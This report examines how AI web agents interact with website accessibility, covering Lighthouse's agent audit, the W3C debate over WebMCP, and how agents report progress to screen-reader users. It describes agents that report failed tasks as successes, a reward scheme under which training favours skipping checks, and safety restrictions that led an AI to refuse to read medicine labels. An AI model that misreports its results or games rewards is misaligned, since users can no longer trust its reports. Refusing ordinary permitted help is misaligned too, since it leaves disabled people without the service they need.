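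From Chrome 150, Google's page-checking tool Lighthouse includes a test of whether a website is ready for agents, according to Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready*. The test checks whether controls have names, whether roles are valid, whether the accessibility tree leaves out anything a user can operate, and whether the layout shifts as the page loads, according to Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*. It also looks for a text summary of the site for machines and for valid use of WebMCP, a proposed way for pages to offer actions directly to agents. Lighthouse reports the result as the share of checks passed rather than a score out of 100.

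The audit should alert developers who never test with a screen reader to missing labels. But Google chose the accessibility checks that matter to machines, and many faults that prevent people from using a site have little effect on agents.

| Fault in the page | People it affects most | Agent that reads the accessibility tree | Agent that reads screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon button without a name | Blind people and voice-control users | Can't tell what the button does | Usually recognises the icon |
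| Menu that ignores the keyboard | Blind people and switch users | Can often click it anyway | Can click it |
| Pale text on a white background | People with low vision | Reads it normally | May misread it |
| Content that jumps as advertisements load | Magnifier users and people with a tremor | Usually copes | May click the wrong thing |
| Video without captions | Deaf people | Gets no text | Sees only the pictures |

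A site owner who fixed only the faults that stop agents could leave the keyboard and caption problems in place. The overlap between the faults that stop agents and those that stop disabled users is also getting smaller. Modern agents combine a page's structure with a screenshot, as web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* explains, and can often work around faults that stop a blind person.

### Do agents do better on accessible pages?

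Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, built an ordinary version and an "agent-ready" version of one online shop, with the same products, prices and checkout. Three AI models from 2025 attempted five tasks ten times on each version. They fully completed 134 of 150 runs on the agent-ready version and 74 of 150 on the ordinary one, and took an average of 6.5 steps instead of 9.3.

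Much of that improvement probably has little to do with accessibility. The agent-ready shop had more ARIA labels, but it also offered its product data in separate files that a screen-reader user would never come across. Of the 60 extra successes, 46 came from two tasks, extracting product details and comparing products, for which data files are especially useful. Counting partly correct answers as successes shrinks the difference between the two versions from 40 percentage points to 13. Ten repeats of the same task also provide much less information than ten different tasks.

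The most dramatic figures come from AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services. A11y explained reports that AudioEye's September 2026 study covered 1,560 attempts by agents on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility faults, fixing them raised task completion from 31% to 96%. AudioEye advertised this as a drop of up to 68% on inaccessible websites, which is the same result expressed as a relative fall from 96%. Severe faults plausibly stop agents, but this was the worst of the six sites, and AudioEye profits from the conclusion.

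Some commentators also cite the A11y-CUA results as evidence about websites. SitePoint, for example, uses them to argue that agents fail on broken pages. The study restricted the agents but didn't change the pages, so it can't show what fixing a page would achieve.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) offers a little more support for the idea that structure matters. It tested four agents, three of them based on page structure, on a copy of a news site. The agents ignored ads that relied on purely visual prompts and clicked banners only when these had a proper button or a hidden text label. These agents are now old, and a stronger one might well read the banner.

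A more useful experiment would change only the accessibility of a page, then give the same tasks to current agents and to people using screen readers, switches and voice control. It would show whether the fixes that help agents most also help people.

### How WebMCP works

With WebMCP, an agent may not need to use the visible page at all. Engineers at Google and Microsoft are developing the proposal through a W3C group, as Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, explains. Suppose a railway's website uses it to sell tickets:

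1. The page registers an action, which WebMCP calls a tool. It has a name, such as "book_train", a description in ordinary language, and a list of inputs, such as a destination, a date and a number of passengers.
2. The browser makes the list of tools available to the agent.
3. The agent chooses "book_train" and supplies "Leeds", "11 December 2026" and "2".
4. The website's own code makes the booking and returns the result to the agent.

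The agent never has to find the date picker or press a button, so it is faster and less likely to misread the page. It must still decide which date "next Friday" means, and a blind user depends on it to mention the date it chose.

Developers can register a tool in two ways, which InfoQ (2026) illustrates with code. The declarative way adds a few attributes to an existing HTML form. The imperative way registers a JavaScript function, which needn't correspond to anything on the page. The difference matters for accessibility. If the railway adds attributes to its ordinary booking form, people and agents use the same form, which gives the railway a reason to maintain it. If it writes a separate function, the agent can book a train even when people can't use the form with a keyboard.

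Developers seem to prefer separate functions. In August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google reported about 172 million imperative registrations in Chrome's trial and only about 20,000 declarative ones. W3C minutes from a few days earlier mention a couple of million declarative registrations, so the exact ratio is uncertain. These figures also count registrations rather than websites, and a single platform could account for much of the total. Yoav Weiss, for example, described putting tools on a large number of Shopify storefronts.

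### The dispute at W3C

Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. Its main objection, quoted in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026), is that if agents have trouble using a page, developers should improve the HTML and ARIA, which would help people too. The team regards an agent acting for a user as "in effect, assistive technology", which a website should not single out for different treatment.

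WebKit also doubts that the tools will be as reliable as their supporters expect. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's point that the specification doesn't guarantee that a tool does what its description says. For a blind user, a misleading description could easily lead to a silent failure.

Google replied that better markup would not be enough. Farolino noted that Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates Mac apps through a separate layer of declared actions, even though those apps are known for good accessibility. He also cited tests in which WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster than operating the visible interface. Weiss added that shops need tools for jobs such as searching store policies and managing orders, and that HTML could not define all of these in advance. These are good reasons to have a separate layer, but they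 don't explain why a person should be unable to reach the same functions.

W3C's accessibility reviewers were more divided than WebKit. According to W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026), members of the Accessible Platform Architectures group (APA) supported exploring WebMCP at their meeting on 1 July, but one called it "not fit for purpose as it stands". Matthew Atkinson, who chaired the meeting, worried about the proposal's privacy and accessibility, but according to minutes from a related W3C task force (2026), he also saw it as an opportunity for disabled people to do much more. In another discussion, he said that many people with mild or moderate impairments never discover the features that would help them. An agent with a list of a page's functions could point these out.

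A week later, W3C's accessibility group discussed whether WebMCP information belonged in the accessibility tree. Atkinson and Janina, who chaired this meeting, thought it did not, because the tree represents the user interface and developers might fill it with instructions for machines. Another member asked whether forms intended only for agents would clutter the tree, and whether people using assistive technology would learn that a page had extra functions, since some will keep agents switched off for privacy or security. By 19 August, the WebMCP developers had confirmed that their proposal did not involve the accessibility tree, as the W3C group had wanted. The question of equal access to information remained open.

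It is unclear whether screen readers are supposed to use these tools. WebKit quotes the proposal as "not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology", but the Web Machine Learning group's draft specification lists assistive technologies among the software that can call them. Andrew Nolan, who helped write the proposal, said in August that other technologies could use it but that agents were the main purpose. It would be worth designing the tools for screen readers too. If a screen reader could list a page's tools, a blind person could choose "book train", fill in the inputs and hear the result without using an AI model. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) says that the readable state and callable actions of MCP, the protocol that inspired WebMCP, closely match what a screen reader needs.

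W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, published interim comments on WebMCP on 26 October. The group was concerned that it could describe functions that human users and screen readers can't reach, and lead to a "web for agents" that people can no longer use in the usual ways. Some members wanted the form-based version fully worked out before the JavaScript version ships. The group still saw value in the proposal but had not reached a final position by late November.

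WebMCP was not on the W3C standards track. Agile Brand Guide dates its draft to 26 August 2026 and describes it as a community group report. W3C also has a draft charter for an Agentic Web Working Group, which was still a proposal in mid-November. According to Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, the draft charter names the APA and ARIA working groups among those the new group would coordinate with. That would give accessibility specialists a formal way to contribute, but not a veto. W3C's existing forum on AI can analyse accessibility but doesn't write standards, according to the *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025).

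### Two forecasts

Flanagan expects commercial interest in agents to affect accessibility but leaves open whether the effect will be good, bad or negligible. Shops might label their controls to win sales from agents, which would also help screen-reader users, or they might build a separate channel for agents and neglect their web pages.

Whether purchases by agents lead a shop to label its controls depends on whether labels cost less than a separate channel for agents. In an invented example, labelling costs $20,000 and brings in an extra $5,000 of profit from screen-reader users over a year, plus $30,000 from purchases by agents. The owner gains $15,000 by adding the labels, and blind customers benefit from work done mainly for agents. If WebMCP tools costing $8,000 would win the same agent purchases, the owner gains $22,000 by using them instead, and the labels would then cost $20,000 to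 earn another $5,000. A cheaper channel for agents can therefore remove the commercial reason to fix the page. An agent that works well from screenshots has the same effect, because it needs neither labels nor tools.

Developers may neglect accessibility without meaning to. On a Chrome developers' mailing list, Goren (2026) observed that developers find screen readers cumbersome and can neglect flows built in custom JavaScript. He proposed tying WebMCP closely to native HTML to prevent the same problem with agents. A developer who tests a new checkout only by looking at it and running an agent won't notice if it no longer works from a keyboard.

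So far, there is little sign that demand from agents is making the web more accessible. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) reports that the million home pages WebAIM scans each year became less accessible in 2026, and that WebAIM named AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor. It is still early, since Chrome's audit is new and WebMCP is only in trials. But on present evidence, the pessimistic forecast looks somewhat more likely wherever site owners can serve agents through separate functions. The form-based version of WebMCP would make a better outcome more likely, as would a rule that every tool must have an accessible control on the page. Accessibility law would still apply to the page in either case, but enforcing it takes longer than releasing a tool.

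### Could AI replace accessible websites?

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen argued in *Accessibility Has Failed* (2024) that, after some thirty years, conventional accessibility work had done too little for disabled users and was too expensive for most companies. He proposed that AI should generate a different interface for each person, so site owners might not need to make their pages accessible themselves. A screen reader has to turn a two-dimensional design into linear speech, whereas an AI system could design something for listening from the start.

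Nielsen was right that a page can meet accessibility standards and still be tedious to use by ear. Many accessibility specialists rejected his conclusion, including Léonie Watson, a screen-reader user who chairs W3C's board. Yet Watson also sees great promise in agents. Osman reports that she described an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them, narrow the choice and fill a basket by voice. For her, this is close to the only way she can shop for clothes independently. A person can want this help and still reject the idea that it makes accessible websites unnecessary.

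A generated interface needs accurate information about the original page. If a shop hasn't described a photo or named a button, the AI has to guess. According to a W3C document on repairing pages after they leave the site's own code, descriptions from the page's authors are likely to be better than automated ones, because the authors know what an image is for. The document describes automation as useful in many cases for still images, but not to any significant extent for video.

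AI systems also build inaccessible interfaces. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) had coding agents build websites and found an average of 80 accessibility violations per site, even though the average accessibility score was 88. Form fields lacked reliable names or labels in 27 of 30 cases, and in 18, keyboard users could not reach some scrollable areas. One button showed the brand name "Epoch" but had the hidden name "Go to course catalog", so a voice-control user who said "Epoch" would probably get no response. These agents were building ordinary websites, and one told to design for a particular blind person might do better. But a site builder can test a shared page once and fix it for everybody, while a generator that gives each visitor a different interface has to be tested across a huge number of possible results.

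Repairing existing pages in the user's browser is a more modest version of the idea. Earlier studies reviewed in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* show that repair can be less successful at scale. ChatGPT fixed 37 of 39 detected faults on two websites, but in a study of 88 sites only about 70% were fixable. Models also sometimes changed a page's meaning while supposedly repairing it. The researchers therefore ran their own repair agent on accessible pages too, to see whether it damaged them. Any product that rewrites pages for disabled people should have to pass a similar test.

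Replacing accessible pages with agents would also shift the cost to disabled people, who might need a paid subscription to use a website that everyone else uses for free. They would have to share their screens with another company, and anyone who didn't want an agent, or whose agent was out of service, couldn't use the site. For people with cognitive disabilities, a simpler generated page could be an improvement over most current websites, but it would have to stay the same between visits so that they could learn it.

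### The precedent of accessibility overlays

Companies have sold automatic accessibility before, in the form of overlays. An overlay is a script that a site owner adds to a website to detect and repair accessibility faults in the visitor's browser, often with a menu of display settings. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay vendors. It alleged that the company had falsely claimed its product could make any website comply with the WCAG standard, and had passed off paid reviews as independent. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC made its order final that April. The order restricts what accessiBe may claim without evidence but does not ban overlays.

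In both cases, the appeal to site owners is that they can leave the page as it is and let someone else's software deal with disabled visitors. Cerovac's *WebMCP and the future of the agentic web* warns against treating WebMCP as a "conforming alternate version", the WCAG term for an accessible substitute for a page that fails the standard. WebMCP would be a poor substitute because a person can't directly use a function that only an agent can call. The overlay company accessiBe now explains Chrome's new test to site owners in *Google Lighthouse's agentic browsing audit explained*.

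The comparison with overlays fails on an important point, because the website chooses an overlay while the user chooses a personal agent. The W3C document on repairing pages makes a similar distinction between changes authorised by the website and changes authorised by the user. A blind visitor has to deal with a site's overlay whether or not it helps, but can switch to another agent or stop using one. An agent's maker has to please the user, while an overlay vendor has to please a site owner who may mainly want protection from lawsuits. Agents can also do far more than overlays, such as finding a product and filling in a form on a page they haven't altered.

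An agent that a shop builds into its own website is much closer to an overlay, because the shop chooses it and may offer it as a reason not to repair the checkout. The lesson from accessiBe applies most directly to this kind of agent. A company that claims its agent makes a website accessible should have evidence from disabled people who have tried to use it.

### Websites that block agents

A personal agent can't help a user on a website that blocks it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California over Comet, the browser used by the engineer with low vision in Colazzo and Anzillotti's case study. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. The court granted Amazon a preliminary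 injunction in March 2026, and an appeals court temporarily paused it later that month, but neither order settled the dispute.

Amazon's claims rest on laws against unauthorised access to computers. The question under those laws is whether an agent needs only the customer's permission or the website's as well. The claims don't concern customers' disabilities, but a ban on agents would do the most harm to customers who can't use Amazon's pages without one.

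Website owners have legitimate reasons to control agents, such as preventing fraud and stopping software from buying up scarce tickets. An exception for disabled people would require them to identify themselves. Websites can't normally detect a screen reader, so people can use one without revealing a disability. They would lose that privacy if their agent had to announce itself as assistive technology, and operators of other agents would have good reason to make the same claim.

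Rules about conduct would avoid this problem. A shop could limit how many tickets each account buys or require the customer to confirm a payment, whatever software the customer uses. According to a W3C community group working on the problem, websites have no machine-readable way to set rules for agents' actions, because existing signals such as robots.txt cover only crawling and the use of content. The group wants site owners to be able to publish such rules, including when a human has to step in. If the human step is a picture puzzle, it will stop a blind customer as well as the agent, and a short time limit may stop someone who uses a switch.

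## Closing the gap in deployed assistants

The maker of an agent decides what the agent announces, how the user stops it, what examples it learns from and who tests it before release, though the maker can't force a shop to label its buttons or let the agent use its site. Changes to the controls are the cheapest and best understood.

### Announcing progress without chatter

A sighted user notices when a new line appears in an agent's panel. A screen reader usually reads only the item the user has moved to, so it would not announce the new line. Web developers solve this with only a few lines of code that create a live region, a part of the page whose changes the screen reader announces while the user stays where they are. A "polite" live region waits for a pause in the speech, and an "assertive" one interrupts it.

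Chat interfaces complicate this because they display an answer a few words at a time. The screen reader may speak every fragment if the developer makes the whole conversation a live region, or nothing if the developer hides the unfinished text from it. Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *Streaming AI Chat Text Is Visual-Only* (2026) describes an NVDA user who could hear that the programming agent OpenCode was "thinking" but never heard its answer. The designer Eric Bailey, who has worked on several chat products, discusses such problems in *Making Immersive LLM Chat Experiences More Accessible* (2026). According to Pipeline Mag, he recommends keeping the conversation quiet and announcing each reply once, when it is complete.

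Announcing an answer only once it is complete makes screen-reader users wait. If an answer takes 20 seconds to finish, a sighted user can start reading at once, but a screen-reader user has to wait for all of it. Announcing one paragraph at a time would shorten the wait, but nobody appears to have compared the two methods with users.

An agent has to report its actions as well as its answers. In the A11y-CUA study, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the default agent made about 105 clicks and key presses per task. Speaking a five-word description of each would take almost three minutes at 180 words a minute, although many experienced users listen faster. The agent should therefore speak only when something affects what the user gets, and use short sounds or silence for the rest. A key that repeats the latest status would let some users check often without making others hear frequent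 updates. Every message should also stay in a log for anyone who misses it.

### Stopping and approving

A stop command needs a shortcut that works in every program, because the agent may be clicking in one window while the user's keyboard focus is in another. Approval is harder to design. If a dialog box opens and takes the keyboard focus, a user who is typing may press Enter and approve a payment before hearing what it is. The agent can avoid this by playing a chime and letting the user press a shortcut to go to the question, though this adds a key press.

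Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a screen reader mode with some of these features. According to Anthropic, it turns menus into numbered lists, and the user chooses an option by typing its number and pressing Enter. It rings a bell when a reply is complete, when a prompt needs an answer, or when a step lasting more than five seconds ends. Before approving an edit to a file, the user can hear the lines the edit would add and remove. Each message starts with a label for its type, and earlier messages stay available for rereading.

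People who use a switch or voice control need the same commands in another form. A switch user's software highlights controls one at a time. If each takes one second and "Stop" is tenth, the agent has ten more seconds to make a mistake, so "Stop" should come first. A spoken "stop" helps people who can't reach the keyboard, but it shouldn't be the only method, because speech recognition works badly for some speakers. No one appears to have tested either form of the command on an agent with these users.

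### One purchase from request to confirmation

Suppose a blind user types "Buy a 10-inch frying pan for under $30". A well-designed agent might produce the following.

| Moment | What the user hears | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | "Looking for a 10-inch pan under $30." | Stop it with a shortcut |
| The search takes 40 seconds | A soft tick every ten seconds | Press a key to hear the current step |
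| Two pans fit | A chime, then "Two pans fit. 1, non-stick, $24. 2, cast iron, $27." | Type 1 or 2, or ask for details |
| The user types 2 | "Cast-iron pan in cart. One item." | Undo |
| Payment is next | A chime, then "Ready to pay. One cast-iron pan, 10 inches. $32 with delivery, $2 over your limit. Arrives Friday 11 December at your home address. 1, pay. 2, change. 3, cancel." | Type a number, with no time limit |
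| The shop confirms the order | "Order placed. $32. You can cancel until 6 p.m." | Reread everything in the log |

The speech is about 60 words long and takes about 20 seconds at 180 words a minute. Nearly half of it comes just before payment, when a mistake is still easy to fix. The delivery charge has taken the total over the user's limit, which a sighted person could see on the checkout page. The agent has to wait for the shop's confirmation before giving the last message, because agents in both the A11y-CUA and diary studies sometimes stopped before the final click.

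With changes, the same design would help some other users. A deafblind person needs each chime as a vibration or a braille message. Someone with a memory impairment may want the payment message to begin with the original request. The ten-person study of Morae comes closest to testing the whole sequence, but all its participants were blind.

### Training on recorded sessions

Good messages don't help if the agent never recognises that it should ask. A11y-CUA and OLLA both propose training agents on recordings of disabled users. In A11y-CUA, blind and low-vision people did the tasks themselves, so a model could learn how they check a dialog box before pressing Enter. In the OLLA diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, blind people gave commands and the agent carried them out, so the recordings are most useful for showing where the agent went wrong.

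To turn a recording into training examples, a developer would pair each state of the interface with the person's next action, then train the model to predict that action. The OLLA logs need more preparation. Kodandaram and colleagues suggest labelling moments when the agent was uncertain or could have asked a question, actions that users rejected, and attempts to recover from mistakes. A model could then learn to pause where the original agent carried on.

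Recordings can also help developers design rewards for training, in which an agent attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues would penalise long recoveries and repeated backtracking, and reward short, stable routes that match blind and low-vision people's strategies. Kodandaram and colleagues would also reward asking questions, explaining the state of the program and taking care over actions that are hard to check or undo.

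These aims can conflict, because checking takes extra steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completed task earns 1 point and each action loses 0.02. An agent that never checks its work takes 20 actions and succeeds 90% of the time, averaging 0.50 points. One that checks takes 24 actions and succeeds 96% of the time, averaging 0.48, so training would favour not checking. If reporting a failed task as done loses another point, and both agents do this whenever they fail, the averages become 0.40 and 0.44, and training would favour checking. A reward for short routes needs some penalty for silent failures.

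Neither team has trained a model this way, and each dataset covers only eight disabled people, all blind or with low vision. A company that trains a model on the A11y-CUA recordings also can't fairly test it on the same tasks.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle. The OLLA logs include screenshots and commands from participants' own computers. The researchers removed identifying details, but some participants kept the agent away from sensitive tasks, so training data collected this way will underrepresent the tasks where silent failures do the most harm. The remote setup in the A11y-CUA study exposed less personal data but lost some personal settings, such as those for braille displays. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest a secure test environment that copies a participant's accessibility settings. A company could add fake bank accounts to such an environment and pay people to use them.

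Participants' pay would be a small part of the cost. OLLA participants each received $100 for three weeks, about 64 cents a command. That is very little for a record of someone's daily computer use, and a company that expects to profit from such records should pay more.

### Testing before release

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues propose three checks as a reusable benchmark. The first compares the agent's success and number of steps with those of people under different assistive-technology settings. The second measures how much of the agent's work is retrying, backtracking and undoing. The third tests whether the agent leaves the screen reader's mode and the zoom level as they were.

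A results table could combine these checks with the items they want every study to report. The first two rows below use their figures, and the third is invented.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Average actions | Average time | Actions spent on recovery | Perception / cognitive / action errors | Settings preserved | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision participants | 85% | 179 | 211 s | Not reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not reported |
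| Keyboard-only agent, NVDA running | 25 of 60 | 211 | 651 s | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Invented agent sharing a session with an NVDA user | 88 of 100 | 60 | 95 s | 12% | 5 / 3 / 4 | 91 of 100 | 4 |

The setup column should give the version and settings of the assistive technology, since speech rate or magnification can change the result. The average number of actions is meaningful only for completed tasks. For example, the weaker model, Qwen3-VL, completed no tasks in the keyboard-only condition but pressed only about 17 keys per task, far fewer than any blind participant would need on average. In the invented row, recovery accounts for about seven of the 60 actions.

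The error column uses the three kinds of gap that the researchers found in their recordings. "Settings preserved" counts the tasks after which the screen reader and zoom were as the user had left them. Silent failures, which the agent reports as successes, are an addition to the researchers' list. Four of the 12 failures here were silent. With 100 tasks, the true rate of silent failures could be from about 2% to 10% of tasks, so a company would need several hundred tasks to tell whether an update had raised or lowered that rate.

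The error columns would take the most work to fill in. The researchers judged all 360 recordings of their two models in about four hours, or about 40 seconds each. That is enough time to check the end state, but not to work out why an attempt lasting many minutes failed. Disabled people would also have to take part, because testing the agent alone wouldn't reveal which errors its user would notice. A company should then add rows for people who use magnifiers, switches and voice control.

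### A process for reading medicine labels

Tests find faults late, when they are expensive to fix. Hu and colleagues propose writing six documents before building an agent, and use medicine labels as one example.

| Document | What it sets out | Example for medicine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task Card | The task, its conditions and what the agent must not do | The agent reads bottles and folded leaflets in varied lighting |
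| Accessibility Success Specification | What counts as success for the user | Doses, frequencies, warnings and interactions are correct, and the agent signals how reliable they are |
| Interaction Contract | How the agent communicates without visuals | The user can move between fields and confirm important values |
| Risk and Uncertainty Policy | Which signs of doubt lead to which action | Blur or conflicting readings lead to a new photo, a pause or a pharmacist |
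| Privacy Manifest | What the agent collects, keeps and shares | It deletes the photo unless the user saves it |
| Autonomy Calibration Specification | How much the agent may do alone as the risk changes | It reads out a name unprompted but asks before setting a dose reminder |

Hu and colleagues work through the first four documents for this case. The examples for the last two illustrate their general definitions.

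Suppose glare hides part of a label, and the software reads the dose as 5 mg in one attempt and 50 mg in another. Under the uncertainty policy, the agent asks for another photo. If the readings still conflict, it reads out only the name of the medicine and refers the user to a pharmacist for the dose.

During deployment, the company tests the agent against a list of failures it will never accept, such as confidently reading out a dose that the photo doesn't support. The tests include awkward layouts, poor light and unusual units. The company then builds the rules into the software around the model instead of relying on the model to be cautious. It also teaches users what the agent can't do and how to correct it.

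After release, the company keeps a minimal log of near misses and corrections and works out which document failed to prevent each problem. It repeats the tests before every update and reverses any update that makes the agent less safe.

Six documents for each task would take a lot of staff time. More caution also means more refusals. *Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026) describes a blind woman who wanted AI to read her husband's medicine labels but ran into safety restrictions. Lamb, who has worked with the American Council of the Blind, argues that the danger lies in refusing to read the label. This is right when the label is clear but not when the dose is unreadable, and a blanket ban treats both cases the same way. Hu and colleagues' measures count unjustified refusals as errors, so they would reveal the problem with such a ban.

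Lamb also describes a blind developer who built a tool with constant feedback from an AI system, then learned from a sighted colleague that the bottom half of the letters was cut off. The AI had access to the picture but had never mentioned the fault. A success specification for design work could require the agent to report visible defects without being asked.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their process still needs testing in long-term use. None of the six documents requires disabled people to help write it, so a company could complete them all and still misunderstand its users.

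### Interfaces that adapt to one person

No fixed set of messages will suit everyone. In February, *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility* (Croak and Sepah, 2026) introduced Google's answer, a framework called Natively Adaptive Interfaces. Croak and Sepah want to remove the delay between releasing a new feature and releasing an accessible way to use it.

In Google's prototype for reading documents, a central AI system called the orchestrator keeps track of the document and passes requests to specialised agents. If a reader with low vision asks for bigger text and a summary, a settings agent enlarges the text and a summarisation agent writes the summary, so the reader doesn't have to find either control in a menu.

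Croak and Sepah describe three other prototypes:

- StreetReaderAI describes street scenes to blind and low-vision people. It remembers earlier views, so a user can ask where the bus stop was and learn that it is about 12 metres behind them.
- The Multimodal Agent Video Player prepares detailed descriptions of a video in advance. A viewer can pause and ask what a character is wearing, and the player finds the relevant description.
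- Grammar Laboratory teaches English grammar to deaf students through videos in American Sign Language, captions, narration and transcripts. The National Technical Institute for the Deaf is building it with Google's support.

None of these prototypes operates other programs for its user. Croak and Sepah describe the framework as validated but give no number of participants, success rate or comparison with existing tools. They do report that, in design sessions with disabled people, asking questions about a scene could reduce mental effort. Hu and colleagues point out that the evidence for StreetReaderAI comes from still street images, whereas real streets change.

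Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest adapting agents to how each person uses a computer. An agent could build a profile of someone's shortcuts, pace and screen-reader settings, then offer help where that person often gets stuck. It could also write tutorials that use the shortcuts they already know. For a new user, it would start from the most similar person in the dataset, but the dataset has only eight blind and low-vision people, so even the most similar one may differ considerably from the new user.

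Nobody has tested these profiles either. A profile could reveal that someone has a disability, or that their sight is getting worse, so it should stay on their device where they can inspect and delete it. The agent should also ask before rearranging an interface, because a blind person who has memorised a sequence of keystrokes loses time whenever that sequence changes.

### What companies publish

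Companies often publish accessibility conformance reports, which compare a product with a standard such as WCAG point by point. Google's *For Customers and Partners* lists reports for many of its products. In December 2025, Google (2025) released one for the education version of Gemini on the web. According to the report, screen-reader users might not notice new or changed content on about two-thirds of the 31 pages examined. Some functions didn't work from the keyboard, including on the page for starting a chat. On three pages, closing a dialog box didn't return the keyboard focus to a sensible place, and on six, zooming to 200% hid content or disabled a function.

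Google used automated tools, manual checks and NVDA with Chrome on Windows. It lists no magnifier, switch or voice-control software and doesn't mention disabled testers. The pages it tested didn't include a computer-use agent. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025), from two months earlier, also relied on Chrome and NVDA. The reports show faults even in the basic chat controls, though Google may have fixed some of them since.

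Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub publishes a similar report for its coding assistant Copilot in Visual Studio Code, based on an audit against WCAG 2.1. Microsoft also promotes the research by Chen and colleagues, in which programmers who use screen readers took on interface design work they had found difficult. One blind developer used to avoid such work but now turns users' feedback into requests for Copilot. Few companies offer evidence of benefit from disabled people's own experience, but this evidence covers only programming and comes from the company that sells the product.

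Anthropic announced Claude Code's screen reader mode in July 2026. Its documentation lists known limitations. The mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running, and it doesn't announce some changes to what Claude may do without asking. If a user is reading earlier output, new text can pull the screen reader back to the prompt unless the user changes a setting. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* also explains how to report faults and notes that magnifier users need a different setting, which keeps the cursor visible. These features are useful, but Anthropic gives no figures on how well disabled people do with them. They are also only in the command-line version of Claude Code, not in Cowork, which more people would use for ordinary office tasks.

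OpenAI and Apple don't appear to have published a conformance report for a computer-use agent. The best public record of faults in ChatGPT's agent controls is the AppleVis thread that Darren12 started. Darren12 reported the problem to OpenAI through the chat but didn't know whether that would have any effect, and another user asked how to report a bug. Setting up a clear way to report faults would take OpenAI little effort, and it would matter most to people who can't use the product until those faults are fixed.

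A complete accessibility conformance report (ACR) can still leave out the features that are new in agents. LoPresti (2026) notes in a consultancy's blog post, *What your ACR has to say about the AI panel you shipped*, that the standard template has no specific entries for AI assistants, even though their answers arrive in pieces and sometimes change on the screen. In June 2026, the chair of a W3C accessibility meeting suggested that AI would need its own set of user requirements. Until those exist, an organisation buying an agent can ask for its silent-failure rate with screen-reader users, and for evidence that disabled people have stopped the agent and corrected its work.

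Buyers should also test the product themselves. *Third-Party Chatbots and Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) reports that chat tools often trap the keyboard focus, lack labels or never announce their replies. Automated checkers can miss these faults because the vendor's code often sits in a separate frame that the checkers skip. Deacon recommends testing before purchase and after every vendor update, because an update can break a tool that used to work.
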